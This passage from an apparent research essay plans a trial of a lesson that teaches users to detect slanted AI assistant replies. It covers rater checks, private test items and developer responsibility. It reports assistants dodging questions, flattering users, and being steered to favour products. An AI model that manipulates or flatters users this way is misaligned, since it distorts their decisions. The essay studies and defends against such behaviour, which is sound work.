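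An imprecise test makes effects look smaller. Eight shifted answers give only a rough idea of one person's skill. If half of the variation in scores is noise, a true effect of 0.28 will look like 0.20. Longer tests reduce this problem but tire people. It may be better to spread many different answers across the sample and estimate d′ for each group, using a model that allows for differences between people and between answers.

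DISARM paid its participants $14 an hour. At that rate, an hour from each of 3,920 people would cost about $55,000, before recruitment fees and dropout. That is a lot for a small research team but little for a company whose assistant has millions of users.

### Who writes the examples

AI can draft the dozens of matched pairs the trial needs, as well as the new ones a lesson in regular use would need every few months. In an earlier experiment with 4,293 voters, the ElectionBot team compared AI-written prebunking articles with articles that people had also reviewed. Savat (2026) reports in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* that the purely AI-written articles were no less effective, once experts had refined the instructions. The researchers still consider experts essential.

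Writing about framing shifts is harder in one respect than writing about an election rumour, where the writer can draw on established facts. The two replies in a matched pair must differ only in framing, but a model asked for a slanted reply may add an exclamation mark or a sales pitch that gives it away. One check would be to show raters the replies without the question or the source. If they can still pick out most of the one-sided selections and substituted questions, the wording reveals the answer and the pairs need rewriting.

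Other raters would then see the question and the source and decide whether each reply is fair. These raters should have different political views and should not have written the pairs, because whoever writes the lesson also decides what counts as a slant. Only pairs they agree on should go into the scored test. It would be better to ask them whether the reply answers the question than which tactic it uses, since even trained annotators often disagree about deflection.

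The pairs should also be subtle, because a test that everyone passes can't show whether a lesson works. In DISARM's pilot interviews, the agent's manipulation was so obvious that people recognised it without help and had little reason to read the explanations, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

Training examples go out of date as models change. ElectionBot, AI Watchdog and the debating chatbot all used GPT-4o, which was an old model by late 2026. The DISARM team chose a newer one partly because GPT-4o has an unusual social style that might not represent other models. A lesson full of gushing compliments could prepare people for a style that assistants no longer have.

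*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), a preprint by the ElectionBot team, compares prebunking to mRNA vaccines, in which the basic design stays the same while the content changes to match a new threat. Applied to the question-checking lesson, this would mean keeping the five steps and updating the practice replies. Every few months, the lesson's makers could put the same questions to current assistants, have raters judge the replies, and replace practice examples that no longer resemble the current replies. Some test items should stay private so that developers can't train their models to do well only on those questions.

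### Whether the burden belongs on developers

A critic might object that users shouldn't need this lesson. A few companies build the most popular assistants, and one change to a model reaches every user at once, including people with no time for a course. Training reaches only those who take it, and its effects are small and fade. A company could also use it as an excuse, arguing that users knew they should check.

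Good evidence supports part of this objection. The accuracy instruction that Costello and colleagues gave their model protected users without requiring any effort from them, which no lesson can do.

But an accuracy rule wouldn't have fixed the reply about solar panels, because its figures were correct. Developers should train models to answer the question first, but they may not always want to. Komissarov cites an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which users gave higher ratings to exchanges with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that tunes its assistant on such ratings rewards some of what the lesson warns about. A shop that builds its assistant on someone else's model can also steer its replies by writing its own instructions about which products to favour.

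Komissarov says users and developers both have to act, because "Neither alone is sufficient". That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean they should share the work equally. Developers can fix a common fault once, while every user has to learn to spot it separately, so most of the responsibility should stay with developers. Training is most useful for faults developers haven't fixed and for assistants whose owners benefit from slanted reasoning.

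Developers could put the trial's questions to a new model before release and count how often its replies fail to answer them. Researchers could also add a sixth group that gets no training but uses an assistant that begins every reply with a direct answer to the user's question. If that group made decisions as good as the trained groups did, changing the assistant would be the better solution.
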